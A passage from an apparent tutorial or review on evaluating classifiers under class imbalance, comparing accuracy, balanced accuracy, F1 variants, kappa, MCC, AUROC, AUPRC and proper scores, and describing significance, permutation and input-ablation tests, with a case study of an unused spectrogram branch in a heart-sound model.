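The majority label is therefore not always the right baseline. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), by van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, shows that the baseline depends on the metric. It considers a classifier that picks items at random to label positive, and sets the share it picks to give the highest expected score. In one dataset, 46% of patients have heart disease, and labelling every patient as ill gives an F1 of 0.63. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, both with default settings, scored lower. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*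 (2023) proves that no two-class classifier that ignores its inputs has a better expected score than the Dutch Draw baseline, provided that the metric does not depend on the order of the items.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. For a prior-only classifier, each class's F1 is the harmonic mean of its true share *π*ₖ and its predicted share *q*ₖ. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, (*π*ₖ + *q*ₖ)/2, and the ordinary means sum to one over all classes, so macro-F1 cannot exceed 1/*n* with *n* classes. It reaches 1/*n* only if the classifier guesses in the true proportions. Support-weighted F1 averages the same F1 scores but weights each by its class's share of the test set.

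Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Here "chance" is the expected accuracy of a random guesser who uses each label as often as the model does. B labels 15% of clips "distressed", so chance is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa is 0.09/0.22 = 0.41. The formula gives 0.355 for Finley's table, as Doolittle calculated in 1888.

MCC is the correlation between predicted and true labels:

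MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)].

The numerator of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), TP × TN − FP × FN, is zero on average for a classifier that guesses at random. Classifier A never predicts the positive class, so the numerator and TP + FP, a factor in the denominator, are both zero. Its MCC is therefore 0/0, which is undefined.

The last column below gives the highest expected score a classifier can reach without using its inputs. C's scores are calculated from its average counts.

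| Metric | A | B | C | Best prior-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 (always "calm") |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 (any) |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 (any) |
| F1 for "distressed" | 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.18 (always "distressed") |
| F1 for "calm" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 (always "calm") |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 (true proportions) |
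| Support-weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 (always "calm") |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 (any) |
| MCC | 0/0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 (any that uses both labels) |

B's weighted F1 is only slightly higher than A's. If B raised 130 false alarms instead of 90, its weighted F1 would fall just below A's, even though it would still detect 60% of distressed clips and flag only 14% of calm ones. Opitz places this metric next to accuracy and finds no clear reason to prefer it.

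F1 for the majority class is even less helpful, since A scores highest of the three. A paper that reports an F1 of 0.95 without naming the positive class might be describing a collapsed model. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the two class names raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 but leaves the predictions and the MCC of 0.72 unchanged.

Macro-F1 is low for a classifier that always gives the majority label, but it rises if the classifier guesses at random instead. The relative gain can be larger with more classes. With seven classes, the largest holding 48% of the items, always giving the majority label scores 0.09 and guessing in the true proportions scores 0.14. A small rise in macro-F1 during training may therefore show only that a network has begun to vary its labels. Opitz also warns that some papers use the name for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision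 and average recall. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5, though for B they are 0.70 and 0.71.

Software can report a number for a metric that is undefined. Baygin and colleagues found that the Python library scikit-learn reports an MCC of 0 for a rule that never predicts the positive class. Depending on one setting, the library can report the same rule's precision as 0, 1 or "not a number". A precision of 1.00 beside a recall of 0 can therefore mean that the model never predicted the class.

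### Skill scores

A skill score divides a model's improvement over the prior-only score by the largest improvement possible:

skill = (model's score − prior-only score) / (perfect score − prior-only score).

It is 0 for the prior-only reference, 1 for a perfect model, and negative for a model worse than the reference. The formula also works for losses, where lower is better, because both differences then change sign.

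Youden's J is the skill score for balanced accuracy. For B, it is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50. The skill score for accuracy depends on the reference. Against the majority-class baseline, B's skill is (0.87 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = −0.30, because B is less accurate than always predicting the majority class. Kappa uses the same formula, but its reference is a guesser that predicts "distressed" as often as B does. B's kappa is +0.41, which shows that its predictions still depend on the true labels.

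For F1 on distressed clips, the best prior-only score is 0.18, so B's skill is (0.48 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.36. If the reference were A's score of zero, B's skill would be 0.48, but a classifier could get part of that by labelling every clip "distressed". *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* supports scaling metrics by the best input-free score for this reason.

### Metrics for predicted probabilities

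A classifier that gives every clip a 10% probability of distress uses only the label frequencies. Each metric that scores probabilities has its own reference value for such a classifier.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall for the positive class against the false-positive rate (FP divided by all negatives) at every threshold. It equals the share of distressed–calm pairs in which the distressed clip gets the higher probability, with ties counting as half. A classifier that gives every clip the same probability ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

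The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it (AUPRC) is commonly estimated by average precision, which lowers the threshold step by step and adds up each gain in recall multiplied by the precision at that step. A constant output has only one step, with precision *π*, so it scores 0.10. Random rankings average slightly above *π* in small samples. Baygin and colleagues note that with one positive and one negative item, the expected value is 0.75 rather than 0.5. The estimation method also matters when a model gives few distinct scores. In one of their examples with seven distinct scores, average precision is 0.230, while joining the points with straight lines gives 0.412.

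The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a distressed clip and 0 for a calm one. A constant *p* has an expected score of *π*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *π*)*p*², which reaches its minimum of *π*(1 − *π*) at *p* = *π*. This minimum is 0.09 for the clips and 0.0099 for an event with a frequency of 1%, so a classifier can score close to zero by knowing only that the event is rare. Predicting *p* = *π* for the clips gives a log loss of 0.325, the entropy of their labels.

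Model D, which gives a probability of 0.4 to clips with a trembling voice and about 0.05 to the rest, has these scores:

| Metric | Constant 10% | Model D | Perfect | D's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.262 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.18 |

D assigns the same labels as A at a threshold of 0.5, but each of these four metrics shows that D has learned something. Compared with the constant output's scores, D's average precision of 0.28 is better than it looks, and its Brier score of 0.074 is less impressive than it looks.

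### When only the class mix changes

Suppose that B still detects 60% of distressed clips and recognises 90% of calm ones, but that distress becomes more or less common. Some of its scores then change a great deal:

| Share of clips that are distressed | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Majority-class baseline | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
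| Precision for "distressed" | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| F1 for "distressed" | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Metrics that depend only on the recalls, such as balanced accuracy, Youden's J and likelihood ratios, stay the same when only the label frequencies change. AUROC also stays the same if the distribution of scores within each class does. Baygin and colleagues tested this by copying every negative item 99 times, which cut the positive share from 50% to 1%. AUROC was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. However, a classifier that knows only the label frequencies would have an average precision of about 0.5 before the copying and 0.01 after it, so average precision rose from less than twice this reference to about 35 times it.

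This dependence is a problem when comparing results from different datasets. A researcher who sees a macro-F1 of 0.74 on one dataset and 0.52 on another could easily conclude that the second model is worse, or that its task is harder, when the only difference is the share of clips labeled distressed.

The same dependence can be useful when judging a deployment, because it reflects what users will experience. In a ward where 1% of clips show distress, B would raise 1,050 alarms per 10,000 clips, and 990 of them would be false. Its balanced accuracy of 0.75 does not show this. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early neoplasia (abnormal tissue growth) in Barrett's oesophagus, warns that even balanced accuracy may overstate clinical usefulness. A low false-positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms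 when almost everyone is healthy.

Reporting recall for each class serves both purposes, because anyone who knows the class mix in their own setting can then calculate precision:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *R* is recall for the positive class and *F* is the false-positive rate. Opitz points out that this works in only one direction, since old precision figures do not yield recalls for a new dataset. It also assumes that the items within each class stay the same. Baygin and colleagues caution that they rarely do in real data, where a change in how common a condition is often comes with a change in the kinds of cases.

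### Accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC

The case for accuracy is strongest when false alarms and missed cases do equal harm and the test set has the same class mix as the setting where people will use the model. Accuracy then measures the harm directly, and A is a better choice than B. Opitz, who takes no side on which metric is best, calls accuracy an important statistic because it estimates the chance that a prediction is correct.

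Critics doubt that those conditions often hold. In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues defend AUROC against an earlier critique and object to that critique's use of accuracy as the gold standard. For a distress alarm, it is hard to believe that missed cases and false alarms do equal harm.

Balanced accuracy also fixes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Each missed distressed clip lowers it by 1/200 and each false alarm by 1/1,800, so one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. If only 1% of the clips were distressed, one miss would count as much as 99. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm should choose a model to deploy by its total errors, counting each miss twice, rather than by either metric.

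Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, defend the metric for a specific purpose. Developers often use one language model as a "judge" to estimate how often other models misbehave. If a model misbehaves in a share *x* of its responses, a judge with recall *R* and false-positive rate *F* will report

*y* = *Rx* + *F*(1 − *x*).

When two models differ by Δ*x*, the difference measured with the judge is therefore (*R* − *F*)Δ*x*. The factor *R* − *F* is Youden's J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference. Collot and colleagues also want a metric that does not change with the class mix or the choice of positive class. Balanced accuracy meets both conditions and ranks judges in the same order as J.

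In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of responses break a rule. A sensitive judge catches 76% of violations and clears 85% of acceptable responses, while a strict judge catches 57% and clears 92%. The strict judge scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the sensitive judge scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges used to help rank five models. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

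Their formula leaves out sampling noise, which can change which judge is better. In their second example, 20% of responses are violations. A sensitive judge catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses, so its J is 0.225. A strict judge catches 20% and wrongly flags none, so its J is 0.20. Collot and colleagues prefer the sensitive judge. But suppose that two models have violation rates of 17.5% and 22.5%, and that each judge labels 1,000 responses from each model. The strict judge then gives the clearer signal, because it will report a difference of about 1.0 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9, while the sensitive judge will report a difference of about 1.1 with a standard error of 1.1.

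For small differences around the test set's class mix, this signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to MCC, which is 0.35 for the sensitive judge and 0.41 for the strict one. In the first example, their MCCs are almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.42. Balanced accuracy beat three other metrics in the simulation, but MCC was not among them, so the results don't show how balanced accuracy compares with MCC.

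The best-known advocates of MCC are Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, whose 2020 paper concluded, as quoted by Opitz, that it "should be preferred" by all scientific communities. They argue that MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and is more informative than accuracy or F1 when classes are imbalanced, according to summaries in *SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026). F1 does not include true negatives (TN), so when Baygin and colleagues raised TN from 0 to 10,000 and held the other three counts fixed, F1 stayed at 0.90 while MCC rose from −0.10 to 0.90.

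Unlike balanced accuracy, MCC also depends on the precision for each class. Its square equals Youden's J times markedness, which is the sum of the two classes' precisions minus one. For B, J is 0.50 and markedness is 0.40 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.35, so MCC is √(0.50 × 0.35) = 0.42. A model gets a high MCC only if it finds most members of both classes and is usually right when it predicts either.

Opitz objects to MCC because adding errors can raise it, as in his example where it rises from 0 to 0.07. He also argues that its denominator favours classifiers that use the labels unevenly, whatever the true class mix, and is harder to interpret than kappa's. He recommends reporting accuracy and average recall together, since they have clear meanings and complement each other.

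When a classifier predicts almost only one class, a single prediction can also change its MCC sharply. If A correctly changed one "calm" to "distressed", its MCC would go from undefined to 0.09. With only 10 distressed clips among 1,000, one correct change would take it to 0.31, despite the nine distressed clips it still missed. Balanced accuracy would rise only from 0.50 to 0.55. Kappa-like measures of agreement have a related problem. *Exposía* (2026), which compares how groups of people grade academic writing, finds negative values for very rare labels despite high raw agreement. The values can fall below zero if the groups give just a few rare marks to different texts.

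Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that the problem is the thresholds that metrics lead people to choose. Suppose a metric adds *a* for each unit of recall and subtracts *b* for each unit of the false-positive rate. The best threshold for that metric is a likelihood ratio of *b*/*a*. For accuracy this is (1 − *π*)/*π*, which is the 9-to-1 ratio that the clips have to reach. As *π*, the event's frequency, falls, this ratio grows without limit, until the best policy is never to raise an alarm. Nikolopoulos finds that MCC also pushes the threshold towards that policy, and that F1 can push it to either extreme. He counts balanced accuracy among the unstable metrics too, but by this formula its ratio is always 1.

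He considers the objection that if the harm from each kind of mistake is fixed, the threshold should rise as an event becomes rarer, so it is sound to follow the metrics. He replies that in fields such as financial supervision, the harm from missing an event grows as the event becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/*π*. That may be true of a bank failure that nobody prepared for, but it is less plausible for a malignant mole, which harms the patient equally however many other people have one.

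Nikolopoulos proposes the metric *R*/(*αF* + 1 − *α*), where *α* expresses how much the user minds false alarms. Its scores, like those of any other metric, have to be compared with a reference value. A classifier that always raises an alarm has *R* = *F* = 1, so it scores 1 for every *α*. With *α* = 0.5, B scores 1.09, only slightly better.

### AUROC against the precision-recall curve

Many researchers regard AUROC as misleading on imbalanced data. The usual reason, given by Liu and colleagues, is that the false-positive rate divides false positives by all the negatives, so it can stay low despite many false positives when negatives are plentiful. *VAE-Inf* (2026) reports AUPRC alongside AUROC partly because AUROC may hardly change when a classifier gets much better at finding rare items. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both metrics for applications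 that must limit the share of detections that are false. It rejects AUPRC because these applications need the highest recall at a permitted share of false detections, while AUPRC measures how small that share is at a required level of recall.

Defenders of AUROC reply that it correctly measures a different property from AUPRC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, because class imbalance should not be confused with the costs of mistakes. AUPRC is usually lower on imbalanced data because the two metrics measure different properties, so the gap does not prove that AUROC is too high. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* adds that AUROC has a random baseline of 0.5 on every dataset. A reader can therefore use it to test whether a model's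 scores carry any information without knowing the class mix.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out how the two metrics differ. Take each positive item's score *t* as a threshold, let *F*(*t*) be the false-positive rate there, and let *S*(*t*) be the share of all items that score above it. Averaging over the positive items gives

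AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) × average of *F*(*t*)/*S*(*t*).

Near the top of the ranking *S*(*t*) is small, so AUPRC gives false positives there extra weight. AUROC gives them all the same weight.

Suppose a model ranks ten clips and places the two distressed ones second and last. AUROC is 0.44 and average precision is 0.35. Swapping either the first two clips or the last two corrects one mistake and raises AUROC to 0.50. Average precision rises to 0.60 after the swap at the top, but only to 0.36 after the swap at the bottom.

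McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on how the model will be used, not on class imbalance. If a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs, mistakes among the highest-scoring candidates matter most, and AUPRC is suitable. In cancer screening, missing a patient with a low score may matter more, so they prefer AUROC. They also recommend AUROC for comparing models whose use is not yet known. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is generally better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

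They also object that AUPRC can be unfair to groups with fewer positives. If the probabilities are correct for the group where positives are rarer, and certain other conditions hold, the correction that most improves AUPRC will almost always be in the group where positives are more common. In simulations with positive rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version it lowered AUROC for the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC helped both. The results were weaker on four real datasets, where the groups' positive rates were closer. They were mixed when the rates differed little, but AUPRC favoured the group with more positives more strongly as the gap widened.

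These results refute the claim that AUPRC is better whenever classes are imbalanced, but they don't resolve the practical complaint about false alarms. A hospital that can follow up only 50 alerts a day needs to know how many of them will be real, which AUROC doesn't measure. Nikolopoulos separately complains that AUROC approaches 1 as events become rarer. Rarity alone cannot cause this, because AUROC does not change when only the class mix does. The negatives would also have to become easier to rank.

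### Proper scores

The metrics for labels or rankings don't show whether 40% of the cases given a predicted probability of 40% are positive. Log loss and the Brier score do respond to this because they are proper scores, which are best in expectation when a model states the true probabilities. Baygin and colleagues made two copies of a set of predictions, then moved the probabilities closer to 50% in one and made them more extreme in the other. All three versions had an AUROC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 76.9%, but the Brier score was 0.157 for the original, 0.170 for the copy closer to 50% and 0.168 for the more extreme copy.

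Proper scores also need no threshold. Canay connects them to MCC by replacing counts with probabilities, so that a clip with a 40% probability of distress counts as 0.4 of a "distressed" prediction. If all the probabilities are correct, this soft version of MCC equals the Brier skill score. For D, both are 0.18. Canay also ranked the same candidate models on different splits of the data for 18 imbalanced prediction tasks. The soft version had the best average rank for consistency across splits, but the models it selected did not perform better.

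Nikolopoulos objects that proper scores average over every item, so they may give too little weight to the rare cases that matter most. Proper scores can also penalise a model that has learned something useful. For example, full class weights raise D's two probabilities to 0.86 and 0.31. The ranking is unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.75, but the Brier score worsens from 0.074 to 0.163 and the log loss from 0.262 to 0.529. Both are far worse than the scores of a classifier that gives every clip a probability of 10%. Undoing the effect of the weights on the probabilities would restore the original scores.

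## Tests of whether one model uses its inputs

Some checks on a classifier need only its predicted labels and the true labels. They can show that the model has collapsed to the majority class, or that its predictions depend on its inputs in some way. Finding out which modalities it depends on requires altering its inputs or training other models for comparison.

### Label counts and recalls

The quickest check is to count how often a model gives each label. On the 1,000 clips, A outputs "calm" every time, so it has collapsed to the majority class. C guesses at random but outputs "calm" 900 times, which is the number of calm clips, so a realistic mix of labels is no evidence that a model has learned anything.

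Per-class recall distinguishes B from C. The recalls of a classifier that uses only class priors add up to 100%, apart from chance variation, while B's add up to 150%.

Recall for a rare class can be very uncertain. B gets 60 of 100 distressed clips right, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 50% to 69%. If there were only 10 distressed clips and B got 6 right, the interval would run from 31% to 83%.

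### Accuracy against the majority-class baseline

B's accuracy of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 89%, which is below the 90% baseline. With 100 clips in the same proportions, the interval would be 79% to 92%, so B's true accuracy could be above or below the baseline.

Comparing two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets wastes information, because A and B labelled the same clips. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test instead, which uses only the clips that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of such clips in each direction, the test statistic is

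χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

B gets 60 distressed clips right that A gets wrong, and A gets 90 calm clips right that B gets wrong. The statistic is 30²/150 = 6.0. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time (*p* = 0.014), so B is less accurate than A, which always outputs "calm".

McNemar's test may find no significant difference simply because the test set is small. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the test would detect a real difference between two models only about a quarter of the time with 500 items, but nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. The epoch-30 checkpoint in the earlier training example has the same problem. It corrects A's errors on 70 distressed clips but misclassifies 50 calm clips that A gets right. Its accuracy is 92%, but *p* is 0.07, so a cautious researcher could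 not claim that it is more accurate than the baseline. Yet it finds 70% of the distressed clips and wrongly flags fewer than 6% of the calm ones.

### Whether predictions and labels are independent

A test of independence compares the confusion matrix with the one we would expect if predictions had nothing to do with the labels. B outputs "distressed" for 15% of all clips, so by chance it would do so for 15% of each class:

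| Model B | Truly calm: expected | Truly calm: actual | Truly distressed: expected | Truly distressed: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "calm" | 765 | 810 | 85 | 40 |
| "distressed" | 135 | 90 | 15 | 60 |

Every actual count differs from the expected one by 45. The chi-square statistic divides each squared difference by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = 45² × (1/765 + 1/85 + 1/135 + 1/15) = 176.

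Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the evidence that B's predictions are linked to the labels is overwhelming.

This result is compatible with that of McNemar's test, because the two tests compare B's precision with different values. Of the 150 clips that B labels "distressed", 40% are distressed. These are the only clips on which A and B disagree, so McNemar's test compares that 40% with 50%. The test of independence compares it with 10%, the share of distressed clips in the whole set.

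Beating the majority-class baseline is therefore not necessary for having learned something, nor is it sufficient. In a test set of 18 calm and 2 distressed clips, a program that flags one clip at random has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 95%, against a baseline of 90%. A model can also beat the baseline reliably with a trivial cue. The model that checks only for "Emergency services" at the start of the transcript is 92% accurate and beats the baseline on McNemar's test (*p* = 0.046), and its chi-square statistic is 309.

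The chi-square statistic measures the evidence that predictions and labels are linked, not how useful the link is. With two classes it equals the number of items times the square of MCC, so a very weak link with an MCC of 0.05 gives a chi-square of 25 on 10,000 items, which is strong evidence. MCC and similar metrics do not measure evidence, because they do not depend on the size of the test set. Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani (2014), in *Statistical independence for the evaluation of classifier-based diagnosis*, recommend a Bayesian test, which calculates how much more probable the confusion matrix is if predictions and labels are linked than if they are not. In their example, a classifier finds all 10 patients among 100 people but wrongly flags 10 of the 90 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a classifier that calls everybody healthy, but the evidence for a link is about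 43,000 to 1. Dividing every count by five leaves accuracy, MCC and the other metrics unchanged, but the evidence falls to about 6 to 1.

The same team had already used this test on brain scans in *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* (Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani, 2012). They trained classifiers to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 1,339 recordings, 821 of them from people without the disorder. Labelling every recording healthy would be right 821 times. A classifier using one kind of brain-connectivity map was right 823 times, and one using another kind was right 816 times. Neither looks useful judged by accuracy, but the evidence for a link was 90 to 1 for the first kind of map and only 1.6 to 1 for the second.

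A chi-square test on the weaker classifier's counts gives *p* = 0.007, which looks like stronger evidence than odds of 1.6 to 1. However, Olivetti and colleagues tested 15 sources of data, and a common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0033. The weaker classifier's p-value is above this threshold, and the stronger one's is well below it. Both chi-square results also overstate the evidence somewhat because some people had several recordings.

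The study's most useful result for judging such tests came from a classifier that received only the identities of the research site and the person, with no brain data. It was right 847 times, and the evidence for a link was about 200,000 to 1. One site had 89 healthy people out of 97 and another had 132 out of 253, so knowing the site alone changes the probability that a person is healthy. Repeated recordings also allowed the classifier to recognise people from the training data.

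Olivetti and colleagues evaluated the identity-based classifier on sites absent from training, using one recording per person. It flagged 23% of patients and 33% of healthy people. The statistical test still indicated a link between predictions and diagnoses, with odds of about 22 to 1, but the link was in the wrong direction, so each class's recall needs checking too. A classifier that combined the identity information with three other sources fell from 80% accuracy to 50% under the same change.

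### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures chance performance directly. It keeps B's predictions fixed, repeatedly shuffles the true labels among the clips, and recalculates the score after each shuffle. The *p*-value is the share of all scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. In *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), the null hypothesis is that the data and the labels are independent.

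With shuffled labels, B's accuracy averages 78% and is rarely more than two points from that. Its real accuracy of 87% is far above this range, even though it is below the majority-class baseline. A's accuracy is 90% after every shuffle, the same as its real accuracy, so its *p*-value is 1.

Other versions of the test shuffle the labels. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) describes software with a fast version, which compares shuffled labels with the original labels without using a model, and a slower one, which trains new models on shuffled labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that shuffling only at the evaluation stage tests one fixed classifier, while repeating the whole procedure tests whether any classifier can be learned that beats chance.

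On imbalanced data, these versions can give contradictory verdicts if the score is accuracy:

| What the test compares | Accuracy by chance | Verdict on A (90%) | Verdict on B (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions with shuffled labels | 90% for A, 78% for B | No link | Link |
| Shuffled labels with the original labels | 82% | Better than chance | Better than chance |
| The model with others trained on shuffled labels | About 90%, if those models collapse | No better than chance | No better than chance |

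The fast version wrongly passes A, because it defines chance as guessing in the true proportions, which is less accurate than always giving the majority label. The retraining version wrongly fails B, because networks with nothing to learn tend to always predict the majority label and so reach the baseline. Using balanced accuracy, which the theft software also offers, prevents both mistakes. Chance accuracy is then about 50% in all three versions, while A scores 50% and B scores 75%.

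Shuffling individual labels can also exaggerate the evidence when items come in groups, such as several scans of one person. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) avoids this by shuffling labels between whole groups, so all items in a group still share a label.

All these tests can miss what a model has learned if they use only its predicted labels. Model D outputs "calm" for every clip at a threshold of 0.5, but its probabilities have an AUROC of 0.75. Running the permutation test on AUROC instead of accuracy would detect this. If a prompted language model returns only a word, with no probability, one can ask it the same question several times and use the share of "distressed" answers as a rough score.

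### Changing one input at a time

None of the tests so far can distinguish a model that combines three modalities from one that uses only sound. To do that, we have to change a trained model's inputs and see which predictions change. The usual methods are to blank a modality, for example by replacing sound with silence, or to shuffle it, so that each clip gets another clip's sound.

Suppose that B uses only sound, and that it outputs "calm" whenever a clip is silent. The results would be:

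| Change to the test clips | Labels that change | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87% | 75% |
| Picture or transcript blanked or shuffled | 0 | 87% | 75% |
| Sound blanked | 150 | 90% | 50% |
| Sound shuffled | About 255 | 78% | 50% |

Blanking the sound, the one modality B needs, raises B's accuracy by three points because B then predicts the majority label every time. The changed labels and the balanced accuracy show that B depended entirely on the sound, but someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the sound hurt performance.

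A prior-only model such as A changes no label in any row. For C, which guesses at random, about 18% of labels differ between two runs on identical clips. Many prompted language models also vary from run to run, so the number of labels that change after blanking an input should be compared with the number that change when the model is rerun on the same inputs.

Accuracy can also stay the same while many predictions change. If blanking the picture turned 40 right answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy would still be 87%, even though the picture affected the answers for 80 clips. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, compares each answer with and without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) is stricter and counts a model as ignoring the image only if its answer probabilities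 never change when the image does.

A small drop in accuracy without the image can reflect the dataset more than the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proves that removing the image raises the lowest possible loss by exactly the information the image adds once the question is known. If the image adds little, a model can ignore it with almost no increase in loss, so training does little to make the model use it. In the ten domains studied, images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

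Blanking one input at a time can wrongly suggest that a model uses neither of two redundant inputs. For example, if voice and face both reveal distress, a model that uses both may perform almost as well when either is missing. Testing the model with only one modality intact, as well as with only one removed, reduces this risk.

Blanked inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on speech may never have received five seconds of pure silence, so its output for such a clip may be arbitrary. Shuffling keeps each input realistic but creates odd combinations, such as a smiling face with a sobbing voice. Agreement between several methods is better evidence than the result of any one method.

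In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) suggest a more selective shuffle that permutes features only within each class. This preserves each feature's link with the label but breaks the links between features. Applied to whole modalities, the test would swap audio among distressed clips and, separately, among calm ones. If a model scores just as well afterwards, it gains nothing from how voice and face go together within a class.

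For prompted models, the wording of the prompt also affects accuracy when an input is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from three benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, a multimodal language model. They either asked the questions as if the images were still there or told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the model was told that the image was missing. On one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

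Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in a different mode when it responds as though it had an image, using hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing. They did not examine its internal workings, so it may instead answer more cautiously when told that the image is missing. Either way, a test that tells the model this may underestimate how much it can do without the image.

### A heart-sound classifier with an unused branch

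Khan and colleagues combined several of these checks in their study of AudioFuse. As the opening section described, blanking the spectrogram input of this heart-sound classifier hardly changed its score. That could mean that the spectrogram branch had learned nothing, that it had learned something the rest of the network did not use, or that spectrograms contain nothing useful. The protocol has three parts to separate these explanations, and Khan and colleagues diagnose a collapsed branch only if all three point that way:

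| Test | Condition for collapse | Result, as AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the branch's input | Score changes by less than 0.01 and by less than the usual variation between training runs | Change of 0.0008 |
| Predict the label from the branch's internal features | At most 0.04 better than with an untrained copy | 0.800, against 0.790 for the untrained copy |
| Train the branch alone | AUROC of at least 0.80 | 0.936 |

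The middle test uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features that the branch produces. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.80, but it did almost as well on features from a branch with random, untrained parameters, since even a random transformation of a spectrogram preserves some of its information. The 0.80 is therefore not good evidence of learning, even though it is well above 0.5. After the branch had trained alone, the probe reached 0.916.

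Blanking might have been misleading because the network had never received an all-zero input in training, so Khan and colleagues also tried replacing features with their average over the training data and shuffling them between recordings. With each method, the spectrogram branch of the fused model scored close to chance on its own, between 0.45 and 0.54.

The spectrogram branch failed because of how it was trained alongside the waveform branch, not because it was incapable. Early in training, the waveform branch's parameters changed about eight times as much per epoch, relative to their size, as those of the spectrogram branch. Starting both branches from separately trained parameters raised the spectrogram branch's own score from 0.50 to 0.90. The fused model then used both branches, but was not clearly better than averaging the predictions of two separate models.

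To test whether network type determined which branch was dominant, Khan and colleagues added an artificial clue about the label to the spectrograms. The waveform branch remained dominant when the clue had an AUROC of 0.825. The spectrogram branch became dominant in every run with clues of 0.966 and 0.995, both above the model's AUROC of 0.943 without a clue. For this pair of branches, the model relied on the input with the stronger signal.

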